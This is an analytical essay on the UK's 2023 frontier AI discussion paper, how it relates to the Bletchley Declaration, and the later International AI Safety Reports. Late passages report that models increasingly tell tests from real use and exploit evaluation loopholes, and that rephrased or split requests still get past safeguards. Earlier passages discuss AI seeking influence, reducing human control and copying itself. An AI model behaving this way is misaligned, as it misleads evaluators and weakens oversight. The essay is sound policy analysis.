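
The summit's scope explains many of the gaps. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government focused on misuse and loss of control because it thought they raised new problems that needed urgent international discussion. It listed misinformation, bias and mass automation as wider risks, and left them to domestic policy and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

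The department applied this division loosely, since the main paper does discuss all three. But scope probably explains why the section on jobs is only about 190 words long. The division also means that a delegate who reads only the British paper will miss any better evidence on automation that another body has.

The government also considered misuse only by "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This excludes most military use and any government surveillance of its own citizens. Annex B has the same limit. It covers criminals, terrorists, political activists and lone actors but not hostile states, which is an odd gap in a security assessment that draws partly on intelligence, even one that openly excludes military risks.

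The paper excludes narrow AI even though the summit's own scope was wider. Wheeler argued that dangerous narrow systems may need special treatment. Someone could build a biological design tool on a personal computer, and because its output is in the "language" of DNA or proteins, even an expert might not recognise a harmful design. Safeguards for chatbots may therefore not work for such tools, and a page on this problem would have helped delegates.

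### Keeping the negotiation open

Policy options are the clearest example of a topic a host might avoid to keep from prejudging a negotiation. In its press release, the UK government said the summit should first reach a shared understanding of the risks, which could "then inform how nations manage them". One of the summit's five objectives was to discuss what measures organisations should take. If the department had recommended licences for large training runs, for example, other delegations would probably have read the paper as Britain's opening negotiating position, and governments that disliked licences might have rejected the evidence along with the proposal.

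The government never gave this as its reason, and its domestic policy could also explain the omission. Ministers kept saying that week that they would not "rush to regulate" AI, as Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's collection. A list of possible laws would have been awkward for ministers even without a summit.

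The paper is also not entirely neutral about regulation. Annex B describes global regulation as incomplete and "highly likely failing to anticipate future developments". This implies that governments should do more, but leaves them to decide what.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Some information was missing because companies had not shared it. A chart in Annex B shows that in 2014, academic teams built 13 of 20 notable AI systems without industry. In 2022, companies built 20 of 21 on their own and the other jointly with academics. The UK government concluded that governments would be highly likely to lack full insight into what private firms were doing, which would limit their ability to reduce the risks.

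For example, the department gave two figures for the cost of GPT-4 in its notes to the main paper. It cited a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that the model had cost over $100 million, and elsewhere wrote that the computing power had reportedly cost $50 million. Both figures may be right, since developers also pay for staff and failed experiments, but only OpenAI could confirm them. The department also relied on OpenAI's own technical report for the statement that models do well in school and university exams. The paper contains even less about models that had not yet been released, although governments would soon have to deal with them.

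Intelligence agencies hold another kind of evidence that readers can't see. The main paper's judgement that AI will almost certainly help less sophisticated attackers is an example. The only source cited for it is Annex B, which has no references, so readers can't tell from either document why the department was so confident.

Readers cannot check how old a classified source is, whether the person who supplied it had a motive to exaggerate, or whether other reports contradict it. They also cannot tell whether it is independent of the public evidence. For example, the department cited users of underground hacking forums who claimed that ChatGPT had helped them rewrite malware. If an intelligence report drew on the same forums, a delegate might mistake the public claim and the secret assessment for independent pieces of evidence.

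Secrecy also makes omissions hard to interpret. Annex B leaves out hostile states, possibly because the summit was about non-state actors, because several of the states concerned might attend, or because the evidence was too sensitive to print. The text is compatible with all three explanations. Agencies have good reasons to protect their sources, and readers can at least check a forecast with a stated probability against later events, but that is too late for a delegate who has to decide within a week whether to believe it.

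Some of the evidence that readers could not check was unpublished rather than secret. Six of the 16 notes in the passages on biological and chemical weapons cite one report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, which the department listed as "forthcoming". That report is the only source for the statements that experts disagree about the size of the risk and that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remain. It appears to be the report that Wheeler helped to prepare, which was due to appear on 30 October, two days before the summit. Delegates who read the discussion paper when it came out could not have looked up this evidence.

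### The dispute over present harms

Critics objected as soon as Sunak had given his speech on 26 October. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that the government still focused too much on catastrophic but speculative risks and too little on the harm AI was already causing.

Four days later, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and Cantwell-Corn (2023) published long extracts on the group's behalf in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation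 about "existential risks" from systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules". They worried about people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, about biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and about small businesses and artists losing out to a few large technology companies. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions.

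Civil society groups inside the summit took a similar view. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), published on the summit's first day, twelve organisations and individuals wrote that a decade of evidence already existed on the harms of AI, including discrimination and privacy lapses. They thought this evidence was enough to justify mandatory transparency and testing. They also wanted more voices from outside the Global North, and wanted any research that informs policy to be unambiguously independent of industry.

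These critics were writing about the summit, and neither text mentions the discussion paper. Their criticism still applies to much of the paper, because the department adopted the summit's definitions and most of its priorities.

The department could reply that the paper has sections on false information, bias and jobs, and that it says its selection of harms "is not to downplay the importance of others". The word counts partly support this, with roughly 1,250 words on societal harms, 1,550 on misuse and 1,200 on loss of control. The misuse section also covers fraud, voice cloning and disinformation, which were already harming people in 2023. Much of the paper concerns ordinary crime and unreliable information rather than extinction.

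The reply is much weaker for the particular harms in the open letter. The 2023 paper mentions lending in one sentence, alongside job recruitment, as an example of a setting where biased decisions matter. It does not cover algorithms that manage or dismiss workers, biometric surveillance, predictive policing or artists' livelihoods. It does have a short section on the power of large AI companies. The section on loss of control mentions medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients, to illustrate how people come to depend on machines, but the department did not discuss what happened to the patients.

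It is hard to defend 190 words on jobs in a paper that begins by promising that AI will transform how people work, even though word counts are a crude measure. Loss of control was unfamiliar to many officials and takes longer to explain than bias, which they could read about elsewhere. The assurance about not downplaying other harms does little to help, because the department repeated it almost word for word in the section on misuse and delegates cannot act on a harm that the paper doesn't describe.

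The critics' better argument is that some harms were already understood well enough to regulate. The department's call for further research made sense for loss of control, but less sense for bias. The department itself wrote that developers can reduce bias when they select training data, during or after training, and when they evaluate a model's outputs. Mostly, they lacked an obligation to do so, and Birtwistle said that "we do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI". By giving the same recommendation for every risk, the department made well-documented harms look less ready for action than they were.

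Wheeler, who supported the summit, reasonably argued that two days could not cover every safety issue, and that it was right to concentrate on problems that had emerged suddenly, had received little attention and needed coordinated international action. According to the UK government's own summary, people at its pre-summit events broadly agreed with the summit's choice of risks. They also raised topics missing from the paper, including autonomous weapons and the protection of privacy and intellectual property when companies train models. The last of the four official partner events, at the Royal Society, took place on 25 October, the day the paper went online, so the department could not have used what it heard there.

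Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, described the summit in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* as controversial for highlighting long-term risks but also as a substantive contribution to global governance. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reported that Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who had criticised the attention to existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the wider range of risks in the declaration.

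### Was the paper too cautious about catastrophe?

People who thought a catastrophe was likely could reasonably make the opposite complaint. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's reviewers, and Geoffrey Hinton, who contributed to Annex A, both signed it. In its paper five months later, the department took no side on how likely loss of control was. A reader who agreed with Bengio and Hinton could fairly object that in most fields a danger of that size would call for action before scientists agreed.

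Two other reviewers had publicly taken a very different position before the paper appeared. Brownell (2023), in *Cohere for AI head urges 'a more serious discussion' on AI risk*, reported that Sara Hooker had refused to sign the statement because it was short enough to read out in full during a panel discussion. She wanted researchers to better explain AI's present risks and promise, and said that one-paragraph statements were a poor basis for policy. Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, an interview with Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, presents both men as confident that AI poses no existential risk. Neither article is about the discussion paper, so they show the views Hooker and Narayanan brought to the review but not what they thought of the finished paper.

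Other scientists would have preferred even less about the distant future. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), a set of reactions to Sunak's speech, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko wrote that extrapolation is often no better than random, and doubted that thinking about the long term would achieve much.

The department could defend its caution as an accurate report of this range of opinion. It also gave loss of control almost as many words as all the societal harms combined, and included the view that such a loss could be "permanent and catastrophic".

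It is harder to say whether the paper should have included probabilities. In July 2024, in the *AI safety* section of their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor called probabilities of existential risk "too unreliable to inform policy" and argued that they make speculation look like measurement. If they are right, the department did well to leave probabilities out. But the paper could still have been more useful if it had told governments which findings should make them more worried. It came close when it listed abilities that could help an AI system escape control, such as copying itself across the internet. But it didn't suggest that ministers ask officials to watch for that ability and report back when it appeared, or explain how much the risk would rise if a test showed that a model had it.

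## Did the 2023 paper shape the Bletchley Declaration?

The Bletchley Declaration shares much with the UK's discussion paper, including the definition of frontier AI and the concern about misuse and loss of control. However, nearly all of this was already in documents the UK wrote before publishing the paper. One unusual phrase links the paper to an early draft of the declaration but is missing from the final text. The published paper therefore probably had little effect on the declaration's wording, although an unpublished version may have had some.

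### The order of events

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April to September | GO-Science researches future risks for Annex A |
| 4 September | The UK publishes the summit's five objectives |
| 25 September | The UK publishes its introduction to the summit |
| 16 October | Date on the draft communiqué; the UK publishes the summit programme |
| 19 October | Bloomberg reports on the leaked draft |
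| 25 October | Officials' target for settling the wording; date on the discussion paper's publication page |
| 26 October | The UK announces the paper and Sunak gives his speech |
| 1 November | Countries agree to the declaration |
| 2 November | The UK publishes its chair's statement; countries agree to support an international report |

Most of what outsiders know about the draft comes from a Bloomberg report by Milligan and Deutsch (2023), *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. They had seen the draft that the UK sent to the invited governments and a separate document that gave 25 October as the target for the final wording. Someone familiar with the talks told them that the text could still change but that Sunak's administration was close to finishing it. Sunak's advisers had already travelled to China, the EU and the United States to work on the communiqué,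 according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, which cited the Guardian.

A foreign ministry that first saw the discussion paper when it came out would therefore have opened it on the day officials hoped to finish negotiating, or a day later. To change the declaration, it would have had to read the paper, agree an amendment with other ministries and persuade the host to reopen the text. Nobody has published the later drafts or said when governments made the last changes, so officials may have missed their target, but even then governments had at most a week.

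In its press release, the UK government said the paper would inform discussions at the summit. It didn't claim that the paper would inform the declaration, and the paper could still inform the discussions after governments had settled the declaration's text.

The dates rule out influence only from the published version. GO-Science (2023) researched Annex A between April and September, so the host had much of the material before the date on a draft communiqué, 16 October. The eight outside reviewers also read the main paper before publication. British officials could have used either text when they wrote the communiqué, and could have shown either one to other governments.

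No public source shows that the 2023 paper shaped the Bletchley Declaration. Milligan and Deutsch described several of the documents that circulated with the draft declaration, including a proposal for an annual scientific report, but mentioned no assessment of risks. That omission is weak evidence that the paper was not among them, because reporters rarely list everything they have seen.

### How the text changed

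The published quotations cover only part of the draft, but they are long enough to compare with the discussion paper and the declaration.

| Subject | Draft communiqué, 16 October | Discussion paper, 25 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | "Significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | Many experts think loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic"; many think it very unlikely | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
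| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | Some experts fear that future systems will do this, "although this is contested" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Narrow AI | Included "in some cases", if it "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | Excluded from its scope | Included if "relevant" and if it "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
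| Predictability | Capabilities "not fully understood" | Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a larger model will gain | Capabilities "not fully understood" and "therefore hard to predict" |
| Developers | Particularly strong responsibility for "potentially dangerous" capabilities | No duties proposed | Particularly strong responsibility for "potentially harmful" systems |

Negotiators mostly made the text milder. "Dangerous" appears four times in the passages of the draft that Milligan and Deutsch quoted, but never in the declaration. The draft called misuse and loss of control the "most significant" of the risks at the frontier, while the declaration says only that "substantial risks" "may arise" from them. In the sentence on how people should design and use AI, "must" became "should", and "clear" evaluation metrics became "appropriate" ones.

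These edits did not bring the text closer to the discussion paper, in which the department itself wrote of "dangerous capabilities". The change from "significant" to "serious" harm may be only stylistic, to avoid repeating "significant" once the "dangerous" capabilities had become "significant" ones.

Two points in the declaration match the paper and are missing from the published quotations. One is that frontier AI's capabilities are hard to predict, which the department explained at length. But the UK government had already described them as "very difficult to predict" in its introduction to the summit.

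Disinformation is the other possible addition. The declaration names biotechnology, cybersecurity and disinformation, which roughly match the three parts of the paper's section on misuse. Milligan and Deutsch mentioned only the first two when they summarised the draft, but they may have left disinformation out of their summary. Even if negotiators did add it, they did not need the paper to do so, because misinformation was in the September introduction and election disruption was in the programme.

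The treatment of narrow AI is better evidence of the drafters' sources, because the host's own documents differ on it. The September introduction covers "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities, and the draft communiqué repeats the clause with only small changes. The clause was already in the introduction before its last update on 31 October, as an earlier copy shows (UK government, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The department's discussion paper, however, excludes narrow AI. If governments had taken the declaration's scope from the paper, they would have left narrow AI out too.

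In the definition of frontier AI, the drafters put the clause on narrow AI between "a wide variety of tasks" and the requirement to match or exceed today's most advanced models, so it is slightly unclear whether a narrow system must also meet that requirement.

The definition is the most obvious match between the paper and the declaration, and it also comes from the September introduction. GO-Science called it "the government's chosen definition", so even some of the discussion paper's writers were using wording they had been given.

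Other passages of the declaration have no counterpart in the paper and must have come from somewhere else. In them, governments endorsed the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a term from the title of the UK's white paper on AI.

### The phrase about influence and control

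The draft and the discussion paper both say that AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", a match of ten consecutive words. The idea was common among researchers who worried about advanced AI, but the wording is unusual enough that two groups of writers are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

Journalists had seen several leaked documents, so the phrase could in principle have come from an early copy of the discussion paper rather than the communiqué. The National also attributed the phrase to the draft communiqué, but its article relied on Bloomberg and is not independent confirmation.

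The declaration's wording shows that the phrase was in the draft communiqué and that negotiators removed it at some point between 16 October and 1 November. Milligan and Deutsch quoted the phrase as part of a passage that begins "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier'" and ends with the statement that the capabilities "are not fully understood". The declaration keeps the beginning and end of that passage almost unchanged, with a different clause between them.

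It is harder to tell who wrote the phrase first. The department used it for one of the two ways in which people could lose control of AI, and repeated versions of it throughout that section. This suggests that the phrase began in the paper and that whoever drafted the communiqué had an early copy. But the department could also have taken it from the communiqué, or both texts could have drawn on an unpublished internal document. The phrase is therefore good evidence that the two texts were linked before publication, but much weaker evidence of which one influenced the other.

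The clause that replaced it concerns "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is close to the September introduction, which describes loss of control as a risk from systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". The new clause leaves out the claim that AI might pursue influence, so a government that regarded that idea as science fiction could accept the wording.

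The paper might have contributed to the removal, and so weakened the declaration. The department had called the idea contested, and a delegation that had seen this could have asked why its minister should endorse the idea without that caveat. But nothing on the public record supports this, and a sceptical government could have objected to such a striking claim without reading any evidence paper.

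### Fewer caveats than the paper

The declaration is less specific about loss of control than the discussion paper, but also less hedged. In the text published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union affirm the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They do not mention that experts disagree about loss of control, which the department had noted repeatedly in the paper.

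The declaration is also less specific than the paper about misuse. The department had judged that existing models gave attackers only limited help. In the declaration, governments say they are "especially concerned" about biotechnology and cybersecurity but do not distinguish the models of 2023 from later ones, so it is unclear from the text whether they thought GPT-4 was already dangerous.

The different ways scientists and diplomats deal with disagreement probably explain this better than any misreading of the paper. Scientists can report that opinion is divided, while diplomats look for a sentence that every government can accept, and they often find one by making it vaguer. The declaration refers to catastrophic harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional", so a government worried only about terrorists could endorse the same words as one worried about AI escaping human control.

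Fortune (2023) called the declaration "a pretty good snapshot" of how the countries understood AI's promises and risks. This is slightly generous, because the text shows what all of them were willing to sign, and some may have believed much more or less than that.

### The agenda and the roundtables

The programme resembles the discussion paper even more closely than the declaration does. On the first day, delegates held four roundtables on risk: misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The department covered misuse, loss of control and societal harms under those headings, and discussed unpredictable advances in the paper's section on how AI might improve.

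The published paper could not have set the summit's agenda. The UK government had named misuse and loss of control as the summit's focus in September, and it published the programme on 16 October, nine days before the paper. The unpublished research might have set the agenda, because GO-Science had been consulting experts since April, months before the UK announced its objectives.

The other four roundtables that day covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Licensing was among the topics for policymakers, although the discussion paper proposed no licences or other duties for companies. Delegates could therefore discuss measures for which the host had supplied no evidence.

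There is better evidence that the paper influenced what people said during the sessions. The roundtable summaries, which the UK government published on 1 November, are much closer to the paper than the declaration is. According to the summary of the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, current AI systems are fairly easy to control because they need human prompting and generally fail when asked to plan over time, and it is unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human oversight.

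The same summary states that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. GO-Science had used the same words about the same threat in Annex A. This is the clearest trace of the published paper in the summit's records, but the summary commits no country to anything. The phrase also may not show what delegates took from the paper. The UK published the summaries after discussing the points with each chair, so British officials may have supplied it.

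The roundtables went well beyond the paper on other matters. Teo's group considered greater restrictions on frontier AI, or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of its development. The group on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, called the risks of known frontier AI an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The department had listed several of these harms in much milder language.

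### Did delegates change their minds?

The British government suggested that the paper had affected what delegates thought. A week after the summit, ministers told both houses of parliament that attendees had "learned of the impact and urgency of the key risks" with the help of the discussion paper and demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's team for evaluating advanced models (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

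This is the host's assessment of its own summit. It doesn't name any government that changed its position or separate the paper's effect from that of the demonstrations. A minister who watches a model help with a cyberattack may well remember that better than anything in a paper with 279 notes.

The ministers also reported that attendees found misuse, loss of control, and leaps in capability particularly pressing. Those are the subjects of the first three roundtables in the programme. People who spend a morning discussing three risks chosen by their host are likely to agree that those risks matter, whether or not they have read the paper. Participants still had "a range of views" on which risks should come first.

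At least one important participant, the European Commission, held similar views before the paper came out, so the paper might have reinforced its concerns but did not create them. Milligan and Deutsch reported on 19 October that the Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. The EU also wanted any agreed approach to fit its own AI legislation and to address cyberattacks and advanced systems that people might lose control of.

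### One host, many documents

A simpler explanation for most of the similarities is that people in the same government wrote all the documents and reused their own material. The discussion paper opens with the same sentence as the September introduction, about a revolution in technology that will "fundamentally alter the way we live". Both also list the same opportunities, from drug discovery to cancer treatment, and the same risks to "global stability" and "our values". The UK government lists every update to the introduction, and none of them concerns these passages, so they were probably in the original version.

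Copying on this scale is ordinary in a government department that has to produce several documents in two months. It can explain the shared definition, the two main risks and perhaps the phrase about influence and control, even if the paper had no effect on the declaration. It does not prove that the same people worked on the documents, none of which names its drafters. The introduction names only Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representatives, as having begun talks with other countries. The different treatment of narrow AI and the paper's many caveats suggest that the paper and the communiqué were at least partly written by different people.

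The order of events is also consistent with the UK having used the paper to support a position it already held. The first of the five objectives, published on 4 September, was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI "and the need for action". The UK had therefore decided that action was necessary before it published its evidence. GO-Science had nearly finished its research by then, so the UK may have based its position on what its own experts had found, but other governments saw that position seven weeks before they saw the evidence.

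### What the chair said, and what the summit commissioned

The Bletchley Declaration does not cite the discussion paper, and the UK government mentioned the paper only briefly in its chair's statement. The government wrote that countries had committed in the declaration to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and that "as an initial step" it had published the paper. It therefore presented the paper as the start of work that the declaration called for, even though the paper had appeared a week before the declaration.

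The statement also suggests that the paper had not done what the UK hoped. Participants named a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" as a key challenge and agreed that an international consensus on capabilities and risks was urgently needed. They would have had less reason to ask for another paper if they had considered the British one a sufficient common basis.

On 2 November, the countries agreed to support an international report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier* (2023) lists Mexico among these countries, but the declaration does not, so slightly more countries backed the report than the declaration. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, a group of academics would write it, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them.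 The report was to summarise existing research on frontier AI without recommending policy or regulation, and the UK was to provide the secretariat.

The idea was also older than the published discussion paper. A document accompanying the draft communiqué in October had proposed an annual report summarising existing research, compiled by academics whom countries would nominate. By the end of the summit, the UK had separated the writers from the countries' representatives and promised a single report before the next summit.

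On 31 October, the UK government published a summary of its consultations in Britain. The summary concluded that a "synthesised assessment" of the world's evidence would bring significant benefits and that the UK would be "well placed to lead on this". By then, the government had been proposing such an assessment to other governments for at least twelve days. The consultations may have strengthened its case, as may the discussion paper, which mainly concluded that the risks needed more research. But neither was the origin of the proposal, unless officials had worked from unpublished versions.

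## How did one host's paper become a report backed by about thirty countries?

After Bletchley, the UK handed the writing to an outside scientist and asked other governments to nominate people to comment on his drafts. It kept the secretariat and kept paying for at least part of the work. By February 2026 the series had three editions, each published in time for a summit.

| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated the Expert Advisory Panel | Summit |
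|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Paris |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | New Delhi |

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was the interim edition, presented after only six months' work. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) introduced the shorter name that the series still has. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is easy to misread as over 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists exactly 29 nations and three organisations. The United States had a nominee on the first two panels but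 not on the third.

The number of experts also overstates how many people wrote the report. Just over 30 wrote the 2026 edition, and most of the others advised on it. A country "backs" the report mainly by nominating one adviser. Some nominees were officials, such as the American one, who came from the Department of Commerce. Others were academics, and Japan nominated a scientist from Sony. The 2026 edition includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

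### How an edition is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the interim and first full editions, and the 2026 edition describes a very similar process.

The UK appointed Bengio as chair. He then chose the writers and a group of senior advisers, and the secretariat recruited them. Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan, who were senior advisers to the interim edition, had reviewed the 2023 paper, as had Bengio. Rishi Bommasani, who has praised the report, has been one of its writers from the start.

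For the 2026 edition, outside specialists first reviewed early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

Panel members can therefore criticise any sentence without having the power to change it. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report, and the chair and secretariat try to get members to agree. If that fails, the chair decides, and he has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Members also agree to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*.

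A member who still disagrees with the near-final version can have a differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so in the appendix to the interim edition. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude that nothing they did would help. He also called the absence of regulation and human rights assessments a significant omission, and asked for future editions to cover them. The later editions list no section for differing views in their contents. This may mean that the panel was satisfied, or that its members saw little point in recording a dissent that would not change the report.

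The UK government said in February 2024 that the climate panel, the IPCC, had helped to inspire these rules, but the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line. It is also unclear how much say other countries had in the rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, wrote that the UK had set them unilaterally, while the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* says its chair and panel agreed on them. Both accounts could be true, since the UK published the rules on the day it announced the panel, and members probably had little time to do more than accept a British draft.

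### Money, staff and independence

The secretariat is based in the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and also has staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. The 2026 edition lists fourteen people in the secretariat, nine of them at the AI Security Institute.

The UK also pays for the writing. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice, the institute needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the second edition. The UK government awarded Mila a £720,000 contract, without a competitive tender, to run from June 2025 to March 2026. Mila, the chair's institute, therefore uses one government's money to employ people the chair selects. This is a practical arrangement for a small project with a deadline, but a sceptical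 delegation could reasonably ask why no other country shares the cost.

The UK has promised to provide the secretariat only until countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home". In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues suggested three candidates, each with drawbacks: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. Eighteen months later the secretariat was still in the UK.

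Bengio wrote in the first two editions that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The government went further, claiming "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first full edition. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the review, in which officials sat on the panel and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on drafts. The editions' own wording, that the experts had "full discretion" over the content, is better. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but he then invited them to submit evidence because they had driven most of the recent progress and do much of the research on risk.

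### Compared with the 2023 paper

| | UK discussion paper, 2023 | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A British government department, with GO-Science writing Annex A | Independent writers under an outside chair |
| Reviewers | Eight outside experts for the main paper; over 50 contributors to Annex A | A panel of national nominees, senior advisers, specialists and, since 2025, companies and a wider range of civil society groups |
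| Government role | The UK wrote and published it | The UK appoints the chair, hosts the secretariat and pays; other governments nominate advisers |
| Scope | Frontier AI; narrow AI excluded | General-purpose AI; since 2026, only its "emerging risks" |
| Recommendations | More research; no laws or duties for companies | No policy recommendations |
| Status | Discussion paper that states no government policy | Scientific synthesis that commits no government |

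Bengio and his colleagues count DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, although the department had excluded DALL·E 3 and an earlier AlphaFold as narrow. They include molecular models because people can adapt them to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. This removes the awkwardness of the 2023 paper's biology passages, but it means that "general-purpose" covers some systems that can only do biology.

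The interim edition still had some of the host's wording. Its introduction opens with nearly the same sentence about a technological revolution as the UK's discussion paper. By 2026, a different opening had replaced it.

### What the 2026 edition found

Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Performance was still "jagged", as the same systems struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

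A larger share of the improvement than before came after initial training, as developers refined models for particular tasks and let them use more computing power to work through a problem before answering. The report's forecast for 2030 was very broad: progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent.

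The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. AI helped most with preparing attacks and was not yet carrying them out fully autonomously, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

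Malfunctions include invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. These matter more when an AI agent acts by itself, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. On systemic risks, the writers found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They also described early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking.

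Safeguards had improved, but none was reliable alone. Models had become harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, though most of these plans were voluntary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still posed the problems the UK had described in 2023. The writers therefore favoured several layers of protection, including measures to help society recover when the others fail.

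The most troubling finding for governments was that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. A minister who waits for test results may get misleading ones.

In the executive summary, the writers express confidence in ordinary words such as "likely" and "plausible", without the numerical ranges that the UK attached to such words in Annex B in 2023. They rely more on describing the evidence. For example, they say that AI-assisted scams are "well-documented" but that systematic data on how common they are remains limited, and that AI has matched human writers at persuading people in experiments. In the introduction, they explain that the evidence is robust for some risks, such as AI-generated media, while for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling,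 laboratory studies and theory.

This explains why the evidence is weak, which the 2023 paper often did not do, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is. The writers tried to be more specific about the future by adding OECD scenarios and capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

### Why only "emerging risks"?

The first two editions each have sections on thirteen kinds of risk, while the 2026 edition has sections on eight. It no longer has sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the market's concentration in a few companies, or the divide between countries that can develop AI and those that can't. The one new section is on human autonomy, which includes people's reliance on AI companions.

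The writers define emerging risks as those that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", including some that are already doing harm, such as cyberattacks. They say they focused on these risks because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because other assessments, including that of the new UN panel, can cover broader concerns. Pouget and colleagues, some of whom also helped write the report, recommended a similar division in 2024. They wanted a UN report on a broad range of issues, with deep involvement from governments, and a faster report on advanced AI by independent scientists.

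The independent 2026 report justified its scope partly by citing the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise" at the frontier. That wording came from the first host's draft.

The narrower scope brings back some of the 2023 paper's omissions. Copyright and the environment were missing then, gained sections in 2024 and 2025, and have now lost them. In his note on the interim edition, Bengio promised more detail on the environment and said he wanted more on the divide between countries. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to the 2026 edition to call for fair access to computing power and data, which mostly falls outside the new scope.

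Another, less obvious drawback is that a minister who reads only this edition will find uncertainty on almost every subject, because the writers chose their subjects partly for the thin evidence on them. The edition no longer covers bias, which would provide a contrast because the evidence on it was good enough to support action years ago.

### A report without recommendations

The chair had to leave out policy advice from the start because the 2024 rules require reports to be neutral on policy. Pouget and colleagues gave the usual reason for this, that scientists who prescribe solutions can lose credibility and get caught up in international politics. The rule probably also made agreement much easier on a panel that, until 2025, had nominees from both China and the United States.

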